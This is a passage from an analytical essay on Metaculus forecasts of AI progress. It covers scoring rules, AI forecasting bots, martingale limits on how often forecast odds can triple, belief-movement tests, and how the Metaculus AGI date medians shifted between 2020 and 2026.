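| 95% | +93 | −332 | +8 |
| 99% | +99 | −564 | −34 |

The 99.9% cap makes −897 the worst possible Baseline score on a yes-or-no question.

An easy question gives everyone a high Baseline score. The Peer score corrects for this by subtracting the average log score of everyone else on the question from a forecaster's own log score, then multiplying by 100. Suppose Alex, Bailey and Cedar forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the answer is Yes. Their log scores are −0.22, −0.51 and −1.61. Bailey and Cedar average −1.06, so Alex gets +84. Bailey gets +41 and Cedar gets −124. The Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, apart from rounding.

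The Community Prediction usually has a positive Peer score, meaning that it beats the average forecaster, partly for a mathematical reason. If two people forecast 60% and 90%, their log scores average −0.31 on a Yes and −1.61 on a No. Their mean forecast, 75%, scores −0.29 and −1.39, better in both cases. This always holds for the mean, because the logarithm curves downward. It isn't guaranteed for the median, which also benefits from cancelling out individual errors and from recent updates by some forecasters.

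### Scoring a question that stays open until 2035

Metaculus weights each forecast's score by how long the forecast stands. In one of its examples, a question is open for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster makes no prediction on the first day, then predicts 40% on the second, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth. The daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, and the final score is their average, +27.

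If a question resolves early, Metaculus gives each remaining day until the scheduled close a score of zero. This stops forecasters from raising their scores by timing their predictions, though it can seem unfair to people who were right. For example, a question on whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve Yes at any time, but No only at the end. If Metaculus averaged only over the days before the answer, first-year forecasts would make up the whole score after a landing that year, but only a small part of it after a No. Forecasters could then expect a better score by starting near 100% and coming down later. With the zeros, each day has the same weight whatever happens.

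These rules offer very little reward on the parity question, which is open for 217 months. If a forecaster posts 96% in December 2026 and a machine passes the exam four years later, their daily Baseline score is +94, but it applies to only 48 of the 217 months, so they end up with +21. If they keep the forecast until 2035 and the answer is No, they get −163.

The reward for updating is smaller still. Suppose a forecaster at 96% sees evidence that triples the odds, raising their estimate to 98.6%. Posting the new number raises their expected score by 1.7 Baseline points if it applies to the whole life of the question. Waiting two months to post it reduces that gain by less than 0.02 points. An honest 80% forecast on a question that lasts a week earns 28 points on average, so someone who wants a good score has more reason to work on the short question. The tripling rule depends on the crowd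 responding within two months to a question where a delay that long barely affects their scores.

Some people will update anyway, out of interest or because they like being early. But the scoring rule doesn't require them to, and the points arrive in 2035 at the latest, when forecasters may no longer care about them. A Metaculus score is a weak incentive for someone who expects AI to transform the world well before then.

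Reciprocal scoring tries to solve this by paying people before anyone knows the answer. The organizers form two groups of skilled forecasters who can't talk to each other, and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. They can score that prediction within days. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and reason well, their best guess at its median is their own best estimate of the truth, so they have a reason to do the research.

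The weakness is that it rewards agreement. Suppose a forecaster notices something that convinces them the chance of parity is 80%, but knows that nearly every other skilled forecaster says 97%. Their best answer is then close to 97%, which doesn't reflect what they noticed. Both groups could also skip the work by copying a public number, such as the Community Prediction. Rewarding agreement is a serious fault when trying to detect a jump, because the first people to see it coming would lose points until the others caught up. Question 1394 is slightly similar, since it also asks people to predict other people's forecasts and can resolve long before anyone knows whether a machine will pass by 2040.

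### Do the best forecasters beat the crowd?

If scores identify skill, one option is to count only the top scorers' forecasts. A Metaculus employee tried this on about 1,000 resolved yes-or-no questions, each with at least 50 forecasters. For each one, the employee ranked forecasters by their record before the question opened and recalculated the Community Prediction from the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30.

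The top five forecasters did worse than everyone else combined. Groups of the top 20 or more beat the rest, but only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters. On questions with more forecasters, the rest did better regardless of the top group's size. The whole crowd, including its best members, nearly always beat the best members alone. Removing the 5 to 30 people with the worst records made the aggregate slightly less accurate.

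Some of the larger crowd's advantage may come from having more up-to-date information rather than better judgment. Five excellent forecasters may not look at a question for months, but in a crowd of 300 somebody will probably have read the latest news. The ranking of forecasters was also crude because new members start with a slightly negative record, so removing the "worst" forecasters mostly meant removing newcomers.

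Metaculus pays a group of Pro Forecasters, who need at least 75 resolved questions and a history of clear written reasoning. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus' own analyses, reports that in May AI systems were close to the Community Prediction in accuracy but still behind the Pros, which puts the Pros ahead of the crowd as well. So a small group can beat the crowd when its members have the skill and a reason to keep working. The volunteers who forecast the parity question have almost no such incentive.

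### AI forecasters

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The cup is a four-month forecasting contest on news questions, such as the price of oil or the spread of an outbreak. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

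Humans took the first two places in the spring cup, and an AI system came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup, which was then under way. A forecast that stays at 15% on a question that resolves Yes earns a Baseline score of −174.

A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a great deal. Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares the results to exhibition matches. Metaculus ran a stricter test between January and April 2026, in which ten Pros and a team of the best bots answered the same 99 questions. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten Pros still finished above every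 individual bot.

ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same problem and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

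Another objection concerns the questions ForecastBench takes from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where entrants see the current market price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked whether anyone improved on that price. By August the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median and the leading AI system came closest. A forecaster could therefore match the superforecasters on these questions by copying the crowd's price.

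Across these results, the best AI systems forecast about as well as skilled humans on questions that resolve within a few months. Metaculus excludes bots from the Community Prediction by default, which probably now makes it somewhat less accurate on such questions. The strongest evidence for this is that a bot can improve a crowd forecast even when the bot is less accurate than the crowd. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) did worse than the consensus of busy prediction markets, but a combination of the two beat the consensus alone, so the system's forecasts must have reflected something that the traders had missed.

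Simply letting the bots in would cause problems, however. In the spring tournament, combining two to ten of the top bots worked well, but the aggregate got worse as Metaculus added weaker ones. The recency weights would make this more serious, because bots can update whenever news breaks, so their forecasts would always be among the newest. If all 173 bots from that tournament posted on the parity question after its 2,800 human forecasters, they would have about 80% of the weight. Many of them might also react to the same headline in the same way, which could triple the odds in an afternoon.

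Bots could also make a jump harder to see. Metaculus tells its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, since the world mostly changes slowly. That advice is sensible for a question about oil prices this quarter, but a crowd of systems that all follow it would tend to underrate the chance of a sharp break. Astral Codex Ten notes that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. A four-month cup also can't show how well anyone forecasts events years away.

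The exclusion is also less strict than it sounds, because a person who submits an AI's answer still counts as a human forecaster. Human forecasters use AI for research, and some presumably post whatever number it gives them. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes how, in December 2026, Metaculus was promoting Autocast, a tool that will forecast almost any question a user types in.

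## How far a sound forecast should move, and how surprise is measured

If forecasters know that good news about AI is coming, they should raise their forecasts now. This limits how often a sound forecast can jump, which helps in interpreting the 80% chance Metaculus forecasters give that the odds on the parity question will triple.

### The martingale property

Suppose a forecaster gives the probability that two fair coins, tossed one after the other, will both land heads. The forecast starts at 25%. It rises to 50% if the first coin lands heads and drops to 0% if it lands tails. These outcomes are equally likely, so the next forecast is 25% on average, the same as the current one. If the first coin lands heads, the second toss moves the forecast from 50% to either 100% or 0%, with an average of 50%, which again equals the current forecast.

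A rational forecaster's probabilities form a martingale, which means the next forecast always equals the current one on average. A forecaster at 25% who expected tomorrow's forecast to average 35% would already have a reason to say 35%.

The property means that a forecast should stay the same on average, but it can still be more likely to move in one direction than the other. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, points out that a forecaster who thinks an event will probably happen should also think that the next piece of evidence will probably favour it. In one of Lewis' examples, a forecaster gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president. Good news for Macron raises this to 63% and bad news lowers it to 54%. For the average to stay at 60%, good news must be twice as likely as bad, so the forecast will usually rise slightly and occasionally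 fall by more.

Deadlines have a similar effect. A comment on *Is Metaculus slow to update* describes rolling a ten-sided die once a day and forecasting whether it will show a zero within ten days. The forecast starts at about 65%. If no zero appears, it falls every day, to 61%, then 57%, and eventually to 10% before the last roll. Each forecast is correct, even though on a chart the steady decline looks like the work of a forecaster who is slow to update. Similarly, a steady climb in the parity forecast would not prove that the crowd was slow.

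Odds don't have the martingale property. In the coin example, they start at 1/3 and move to either 1 or 0, for an average of 1/2. A rational forecaster should therefore expect their odds to rise on average, so a rule about odds has to be calculated separately.

### How often the odds can triple

When the first coin lands heads, the odds triple from 1/3 to 1. This happens half the time, which is the highest chance of tripling possible for a rational forecaster who starts at 25%.

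A betting argument of the kind used by Aldous (2013), in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, shows why. Suppose a share pays one dollar if an event happens, and its price always equals a rational forecaster's probability. A bettor buys it at price p and plans to sell as soon as the price reaches a higher level x. If the event happens, the price has to reach x on its way to a dollar. So if the price never reaches x, the event has failed and the share is worthless. The bettor ends up with at least x or with nothing. Since no betting plan makes a profit on average at fair prices, the chance of reaching x, multiplied by x, can't be more than p:

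chance of ever reaching x ≤ p / x

For the odds to triple, x must be 3p / (1 + 2p), which gives:

chance that the odds ever triple ≤ (1 + 2p) / 3

| Starting forecast | Forecast after tripling | Highest possible chance of a tripling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 40% |
| 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% | 67% |
| 80% | 92.3% | 87% |
| 96% | 98.6% | 97% |

*Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts* (Pipping-Gamón and Wyner, 2026) gives a separate formula for events that don't happen, by which the odds triple at most one time in three. If the event does happen, the forecast goes to 100%, so the odds are certain to triple. Starting from 50%, the overall chance is therefore at most 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3, or 67%, as in the table.

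The chance that the odds triple equals this limit only if the forecast never jumps past the level at which they have exactly tripled. The coin forecast meets this condition because a first head takes it to exactly 50%. At the other extreme, if nobody learns anything until the answer arrives, the forecast jumps straight to 0% or 100%, and the odds triple only when the answer is Yes, which has probability p. The chance of a tripling is therefore between 10% and 40% for a forecast that starts at 10%, and between 96% and 97% for one that starts at 96%.

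Even a perfect forecaster will have many false alarms. If neither team starts a game with more than a 90% chance of winning, the eventual loser should reach 90% at some point in about one game in nine. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner compared this theory with live forecasts from the sports network ESPN for 1,832 American football games and 8,261 basketball games. The football forecasts fitted the theory well. In basketball, peaks that should have occurred in at most 10% of games occurred in 13%. This suggests that the forecasts moved too far in response to the score, though the excess could also be a side effect of how ESPN publishes its forecasts.

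### What the 80% on question 1394 means

From 96%, the odds will very likely triple at some point, provided that forecasting continues until the answer is known. The main doubt is whether they will triple within two months, so a forecast on question 1394 depends mostly on how close together the news arrives.

Suppose the parity forecast rises from 96% at the start of 2027 to the 99.9% cap when forecasting closes in January 2035. The odds go from 24 to 999, about a 42-fold rise. At a constant rate, they would grow by about 8% every two months, far short of the tripling needed to meet the rule. One two-month window would have to bring as much news as 28 months at the average rate. This is not a demanding requirement, even if no machine passes the exam, because news about AI often arrives with a major new model. The 80% is therefore weak evidence that the crowd expects a sharp takeoff.

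The same 80% would mean more if the parity forecast were low, because a sound forecast can have an 80% chance of its odds tripling only if it starts at 70% or higher. In April 2021, when the median was 54%, the highest possible chance was 69%. A crowd that gave 80% then would have been expecting its own forecast to rise without having raised it yet, unless it expected a dip first.

Dips matter because the limit applies to one fixed starting point, while the two months in Tamay's rule can start at any time. If the forecast falls from 96% to 92% and then recovers to 97.2%, the odds have tripled from the low point but are only 1.4 times what they were at the start. A crowd whose forecast fluctuates a lot therefore has more chances to meet the rule than a steadier crowd with the same views about AI.

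### Belief movement

Some of that jitter may be a sensible response to news and some may be overreaction. Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019) provides a way to test for overreaction without judging the news. It defines belief movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. Uncertainty is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

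The two coins show how this works:

| Tosses | Forecasts | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

The average movement is 0.1875. The uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75, also 0.1875, and always ends at zero.

The proof takes one line of algebra. If a forecast moves from p to p′, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is:

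(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

Since p′ equals p on average, the right-hand side is zero on average.

Suppose a forecaster overreacts to the first head and goes to 70% instead of 50%. Half the time they then have to drop to 0%. Their average movement is 0.2775, which is 48% more than the uncertainty they started with. A forecaster who underreacts and goes only to 40% averages 0.1725, which is 8% less than that uncertainty. Excess movement is therefore a sign that a forecaster keeps changing their mind without learning enough to justify it.

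Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts of 291 geopolitical events by 3,408 volunteers. The forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified, and volunteers whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of the year tended to do the same in the second half. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much. Computer-generated estimates of each team's chances on the baseball site Fangraphs moved 7% too little.

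Forecasts on a single question rarely show whether a forecaster is rational. Starting from 50%, a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07. Each swing between 50% and 80% adds 0.09, so exceeding that level would take two dozen swings. The three known readings of the parity forecast (54%, 97.5% and 96%) give a movement of 0.189 and a reduction in uncertainty of 0.210. These figures are close, but they could hardly have shown much either way.

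The test also gives little weight to the kind of jump that Tamay's rule is meant to detect. Going from 96% to 98.6% triples the odds, as does going from 50% to 75%, but the first change adds only 0.0007 to belief movement while the second adds 0.0625. Other versions of the test use logarithms and give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%.

Total movement can also look normal when two kinds of error cancel out. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they will revise their forecasts too much after minor product launches and too little after a real breakthrough, when a measure of jumps matters most.

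For a forecast of a date or a quantity, the test also requires information about how widely the possible answers are spread. Expected movement equals the expected reduction in variance, which measures that spread. A three-year change in someone's average date for AGI might be large if they had been confident to within five years, but it is small if their range covered a century. Augenblick and Rabin prove that without some information about the spread, no series of such averages can be ruled out as too erratic to be rational.

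### Why a crowd's median can break the rule

The martingale property depends on each forecast using at least the information behind the earlier ones, a condition Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) make explicit in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*. A crowd's median forecast can fail to meet this condition even if every member is rational.

Suppose a robot demonstration will succeed only if all three of its parts work, and each independently has a 90% chance of working. Three forecasters start at 0.9³, or 72.9%, and each then privately inspects a different part. A forecaster whose part works moves to 81%, and one whose part is broken moves to 0%. Each forecaster is individually rational, because the expected forecast after inspection is 0.9 × 81% + 0.1 × 0%, or 72.9%, the same as the starting forecast.

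The median falls to 0% only if at least two parts are broken, which has a 2.8% chance of happening. Otherwise it rises to 81%. On average it moves to 78.7%, almost six points above where it started, so an outsider could predict its direction and make money betting on it. About a quarter of the time, exactly one part is broken, and the median rises even though one forecaster knows that the demonstration will fail.

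Real crowds have other problems, such as members who join, leave or forget to update. *Is Metaculus slow to update* checked whether one day's change in the median predicted the next day's, using about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. In general, a rise was more likely to be followed by a fall, probably because single forecasts had moved the median at random. On the questions with the most predictions, there was a hint that changes instead continued in the same direction, as one would expect if some people update late. The post's author was not fully convinced that this effect was real.

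### Grilo's test of Metaculus forecasts

*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* applies the belief-movement test to the Community Prediction on 5,335 Metaculus questions, 199 of them in the artificial intelligence category. Vasco Grilo collected the data in March 2023, the day before OpenAI released GPT-4. Grilo used only the second half of each question's life, assuming that early forecasts were less reliable.

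| | All questions | AI questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 5,335 | 199 |
| Average belief movement | 0.0238 | 0.0219 |
| Average reduction in uncertainty | 0.0191 | 0.0144 |
| Movement divided by reduction | 1.25 | 1.52 |
| Average Brier score | 0.151 | 0.230 |

The forecasts moved about 25% more than they should have overall, and about 52% more on AI, but Grilo could not reject the hypothesis that the crowd was updating rationally. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis is true, and researchers usually reject a hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. The average p-value was about 0.42 overall and 0.41 for AI.

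This is weak support for the crowd. Grilo tested each question separately and then averaged the p-values, but a single question has too little movement to reveal much. Augenblick and Rabin advise pooling forecasts until their total movement is at least 3. The 199 AI questions have a combined movement of about 4.4, so a pooled test was possible and might have given a different result. The data also mix probabilities with forecasts of dates and quantities, for which p(1 − p) is the wrong measure of uncertainty.

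The Brier scores are more worrying. The crowd averaged 0.230 on AI, barely better than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% to everything, though that average covers only 33 resolved yes-or-no questions. Across questions of all kinds, those with more excess movement also had worse Brier scores. This is more likely because hard questions produce both large revisions and large errors than because updating made the forecasts worse, as some readers concluded.

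These results describe the Metaculus crowd before most of the recent progress in AI. Newer studies have tested language models and AI agents instead, so the crowd still needs a new test. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests language models on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket by checking whether a model's current belief predicts the direction of its next change. If beliefs above 50% tend to rise further and those below tend to fall, the model is entrenching its first opinion, while the reverse pattern indicates overreaction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses both this test and the belief-movement test on AI agents. Wilkinson and Ferro offer a test for whole distributions, which would suit a crowd that gives a range of dates for AGI.

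### Measuring surprise at an outcome

Once the answer to a question is known, forecasters can measure how surprising it was. The simplest measure is surprisal, minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. An outcome given a 50% chance has 1 bit of surprisal, one given 5% has 4.3 bits, and one given 0.1% has about 10.

Surprisal can mislead when there are many possible answers. If a forecaster spreads their probability evenly over every day of the next ten years, each day has a chance of about 1 in 3,650. Whichever day turns out to be right will then have a surprisal of almost 12 bits, even though a date in the middle of the range wouldn't astonish anyone.

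The outcome's percentile avoids this problem. It is the probability forecasters gave to that result or a lower one, so if a result is at the 97th percentile, they gave only a 3% chance to anything higher. If forecasts are well calibrated, the percentiles over many questions should spread evenly from 0 to 100, with about one in ten above the 90th. If three in ten are above it, forecasters have been guessing too low.

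A Bayes factor compares two rival views. It is the probability that one view gave to the outcome divided by the probability that the other gave to it, and it is the number by which the odds between the two views should change. Suppose one group expects gradual progress on a benchmark and another thinks a jump is quite possible:

| Score | Gradual view | Jump view | Surprisal on gradual view | Bayes factor for jump view |
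|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 50% | 40% | 1.0 bits | 0.8 |
| 60 to 70 | 35% | 15% | 1.5 bits | 0.43 |
| 70 to 80 | 12% | 15% | 3.1 bits | 1.25 |
| Above 80 | 3% | 30% | 5.1 bits | 10 |

A score of 75 would surprise the first group, but it should hardly change anyone's mind about which group is right, because the second group gave it almost as low a probability. A score of 85 should move an undecided reader from 50% to 91% in favour of the jump view. The Bayes factor is the most useful of the three measures for a debate about sharp progress, but both sides must state their probabilities beforehand.

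One outcome is still weak evidence for choosing between two similar forecasts. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) note in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that it takes many questions to tell a well-calibrated 70% forecast from a poorly calibrated 60% forecast. If the event happens, the Bayes factor in favour of the 70% forecast is only 1.17.

### Related questions and thresholds chosen afterwards

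Adding questions helps less if they depend on the same thing. Suppose forecasters give a 10% chance to a record score on each of five benchmarks, and all five records fall. If the questions were independent, the probability of this was 1 in 100,000, which is 16.6 bits of surprise. But one unusually strong model may have broken all five records, in which case the questions were not independent.

Suppose there was a 10% chance of such a model appearing, and that it had an 82% chance of breaking each record, compared with 2% for an ordinary model. Each record still had a 10% chance of being broken. The probability of all five being broken was about 1 in 27, or 4.8 bits of surprise. After the first record was broken, the chance of the second rose to 68%, so the second added only about half a bit. Counting the records as five separate surprises would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

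A similar error occurs when people choose what counts as surprising after they have seen the results. Somebody who checks 20 independent questions, each with a 5% chance of a surprising outcome, has a 64% chance of finding at least one. People can also choose afterwards how large a jump must be to count. Starting from 50%, the odds have up to a 75% chance of doubling at some point, up to a 67% chance of tripling, and up to a 55% chance of rising tenfold. Somebody who sees the odds rise 2.5-fold can call it a surprise by setting the threshold at doubling.

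The 2012 race for the Republican presidential nomination in the United States shows how much the threshold can matter. Commentators thought that an unusual number of candidates had surged and then faded. Aldous compared their prices on the prediction market Intrade with the number of candidates who should reach each level if prices are martingales:

| Price reached at some point | Candidates expected | Candidates observed |
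|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 3 | 3 |
| 20% | 5 | 5 |
| 16.6% | 6 | 9 |
| 12.5% | 8 | 10 |

At a level of 20% the race looks entirely normal, but at 16.6% it has 50% more candidates than expected. Someone who chose the level afterwards could have argued that the race was normal or that it was surprising.

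## Metaculus forecasts of the date of AGI, 2020 to 2026

Since 2024 the parity forecast has been too close to its ceiling to reveal much about sudden changes in opinion. Metaculus also asks when AGI will arrive, and those forecasts have more room to move. In 2020 the median date for the first general AI system was about 50 years away. By the summer of 2023 it was October 2031. By February 2026 it had slipped to 2033, but later that year it moved earlier, to November 2030.

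### The two date questions

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date when somebody announces a single system that can do four things, all easy for a typical college graduate:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for chatbots that judges mistake for people
- do well on the Winograd schema challenge, the test of understanding pronouns
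- score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), question 5121, opened that August and runs until December 2199. Its four conditions are harder, and only some humans need to be able to meet them:

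- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions to unmask the machine
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, when fitted with a suitable robot body
- average at least 90% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many academic subjects
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one attempt at each

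The system must also be "unified". For example, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copies the question, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress on the model car. A laboratory couldn't qualify by bundling four specialist programs.

The general AI question can resolve in three ways: someone demonstrates a system that meets every condition, a system's developers state confidently and credibly that it would meet them, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts decides by majority vote. Greg Brockman's remark that "we're there" with GPT-6 Astra would not be enough, because he didn't name a test. The question resolves to the date when the developers first described the system in public, even if the ruling comes much later, so a date that has already passed can still turn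 out to be correct.

### Which conditions AI has met

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four conditions for weakly general AI as met. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge, GPT-4 with the SAT, and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, which left only the video game Montezuma's Revenge. But the question requires a single system to meet all four conditions. A current model could very probably repeat the three results, but someone would still have to get it to play Montezuma's Revenge.

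For the general AI question, the exam condition is the easiest to confirm. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 88.7% on MMLU in 2024, and newer models have passed 90%. The APPS condition is harder to judge because developers rarely report scores on this programming benchmark. GPT-4 solved only 22% of its problems, but AI has become far better at programming since then. Nobody appears to have run a two-hour Turing test that Metaculus accepted, or shown a general system building the model Ferrari.

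Neither question had resolved at the latest reading, which dates from between mid-May and late October 2026.

### How the medians moved

| Reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 | about 2070 |
| Summer 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Winter 2024–25 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| Summer 2025 | May 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
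| By June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| By October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The 2020 figure for general AI comes from *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts written by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The other figures up to July 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

The early decline was probably less steady than it appears in the table. The median of 2038 that Carlsmith cited in April 2021 is earlier than either figure for the summer of 2022. If it came from one of these two questions, that question's median must have moved later between those dates.

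The largest change came the following year, when the forecast date for general AI moved about 26 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and The Decoder says advances in language models were probably the reason. 80,000 Hours notes that AI researchers' median date for machines that can do every task better or more cheaply than humans also moved earlier, by 13 years, between surveys in 2022 and 2023.

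By February 2025 the Metaculus median for general AI had fallen to April 2030. Between February and October, the forecast date moved 38 months later. Most of that shift must have had causes other than disappointment with GPT-5, because the median had already moved 27 months, to July 2032, by 9 August, two days after OpenAI released the model.

The forecast hardly moved in early 2026. It was April 2033 on 26 February, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, and September 2032 on 15 March, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. By June it was February 2033. It fell to November 2030 some time after the March reading and before the end of October. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced a solution to a famous mathematics problem, but it isn't clear whether the forecast had already fallen by then.

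The median can also move without any news, since the newest 60 or so of the 1,900 forecasts on the general AI question have half the total weight. The reward for careful forecasting is even smaller than on the parity question. The general AI question runs for 179 years, so if it resolved after ten, even excellent forecasts would earn less than 6% of the available points.

Some forecasts look careless. In December 2024, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* still showed a 0.4% chance of a date before 27 March 2020, though no system had come close to meeting the conditions by then.

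### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Many individual forecasters also changed direction. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks 15 forecasts, including Metaculus's and those of FutureSearch itself, a company that builds AI forecasters. It defines the target as the date when AI can do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people, though the author admits that this definition fits some of the forecasts only loosely.

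From 2023 to early 2025, most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier. During 2025 several moved them later, including the Metaculus crowd, Anthropic head Dario Amodei, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who published a revision moved their date earlier. The author connects this change with rapid progress at Anthropic.

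Each month that passes without AGI pushes the median later, even without bad news. In February 2025 the Metaculus crowd gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 10 October 2026. If the crowd spread that chance evenly over the intervening months, about 11 percentage points fell before the end of October 2025. Removing them moves the median from April 2030 to around January 2032, which accounts for 21 months of the 38-month shift.

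For weakly general AI, the passage of time alone would have delayed the median by more than it actually moved. Starting from the December 2024 forecast, the same calculation gives a median of about July 2028 by the end of October 2025, but the actual median was October 2027. The crowd had either become slightly more optimistic about that question or not fully adjusted its forecast for the time that had passed. These are rough upper estimates of the effect of passing time, because forecasters may keep some probability on past dates if they think an existing system will later qualify.

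A drift like this is consistent with the martingale property, because the small delays in the expected date balance the chance that AGI arrives and the date jumps to the present.

Forecasters would be at fault, though, if they could tell which way their forecasts would move on average and didn't adjust them now. FutureSearch's post admits to a feeling about the direction of the next revision, and treats such feelings as evidence for revising now.

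So many forecasters moving together is weaker evidence of such a fault than it seems. They read the same news, so their revisions are far from independent. The tracker also includes only people who have published at least two forecasts, and people have more reason to publish again when they have changed their minds. And anyone who predicted in early 2025 that dates would keep getting earlier, as they had for two years, would have been wrong.

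The timing of the Metaculus forecast is more suspicious. Everyone on the tracker who revised their forecast in early 2026 chose an earlier date, while the Metaculus median stayed within nine months of its October value. The median then moved more than two years earlier. Someone who saw the individual revisions in April could have correctly guessed that the crowd would follow. This is only one case, and there is an innocent explanation, which is that the individuals were forecasting mental work, while the crowd also had to consider a robot building a model car.

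In hindsight, the shift to later dates in 2025 looks like a move in the wrong direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months and finds that most people expected slower progress than occurred. Todd did too, and explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. A rational forecaster could have predicted a slowdown and been unlucky.

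### Turning dates into odds

Modest evidence can shift a median date by decades when that date is far in the future, so a move of 26 years is not necessarily much more dramatic than a move of two. To apply the tripling rule, we need to pick a fixed year and work out how likely the crowd thought AGI was by that year.

Metaculus publishes three points on each date forecast. The forecast from the first half of 2026 had a median of February 2033 and quartiles of March 2029 and June 2041. In other words, the crowd gave a 25% chance by March 2029, 50% by February 2033 and 75% by June 2041. The end of 2030 is about 46% of the way from the first of these dates to the second. If the probability builds up evenly between them, the chance by the end of 2030 is:

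25% + 0.46 × 25% = 36%

The same method works for the other readings that come with quartiles:

| Reading | Median | Chance by end of 2030 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 52% | 1.10 |
| August 2025 | July 2032 | 42% | 0.72 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | 37% | 0.58 |
| By June 2026 | February 2033 | 36% | 0.57 |
| By October 2026 | November 2030 | 51% | 1.03 |

The odds fell by almost half during 2025, then rose about 1.8-fold in 2026. Even if the whole rise had happened at once, it would not have counted as a tripling. The rise is similar whichever year is chosen, at about 1.7-fold for March 2028 and 1.9-fold for October 2036.

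Tripling the odds from a 36% chance would require a 63% chance. If the forecast distribution kept its latest shape, a 63% chance would put the median at around the start of 2028. The crowd would have had to move its median date five years earlier within two months.

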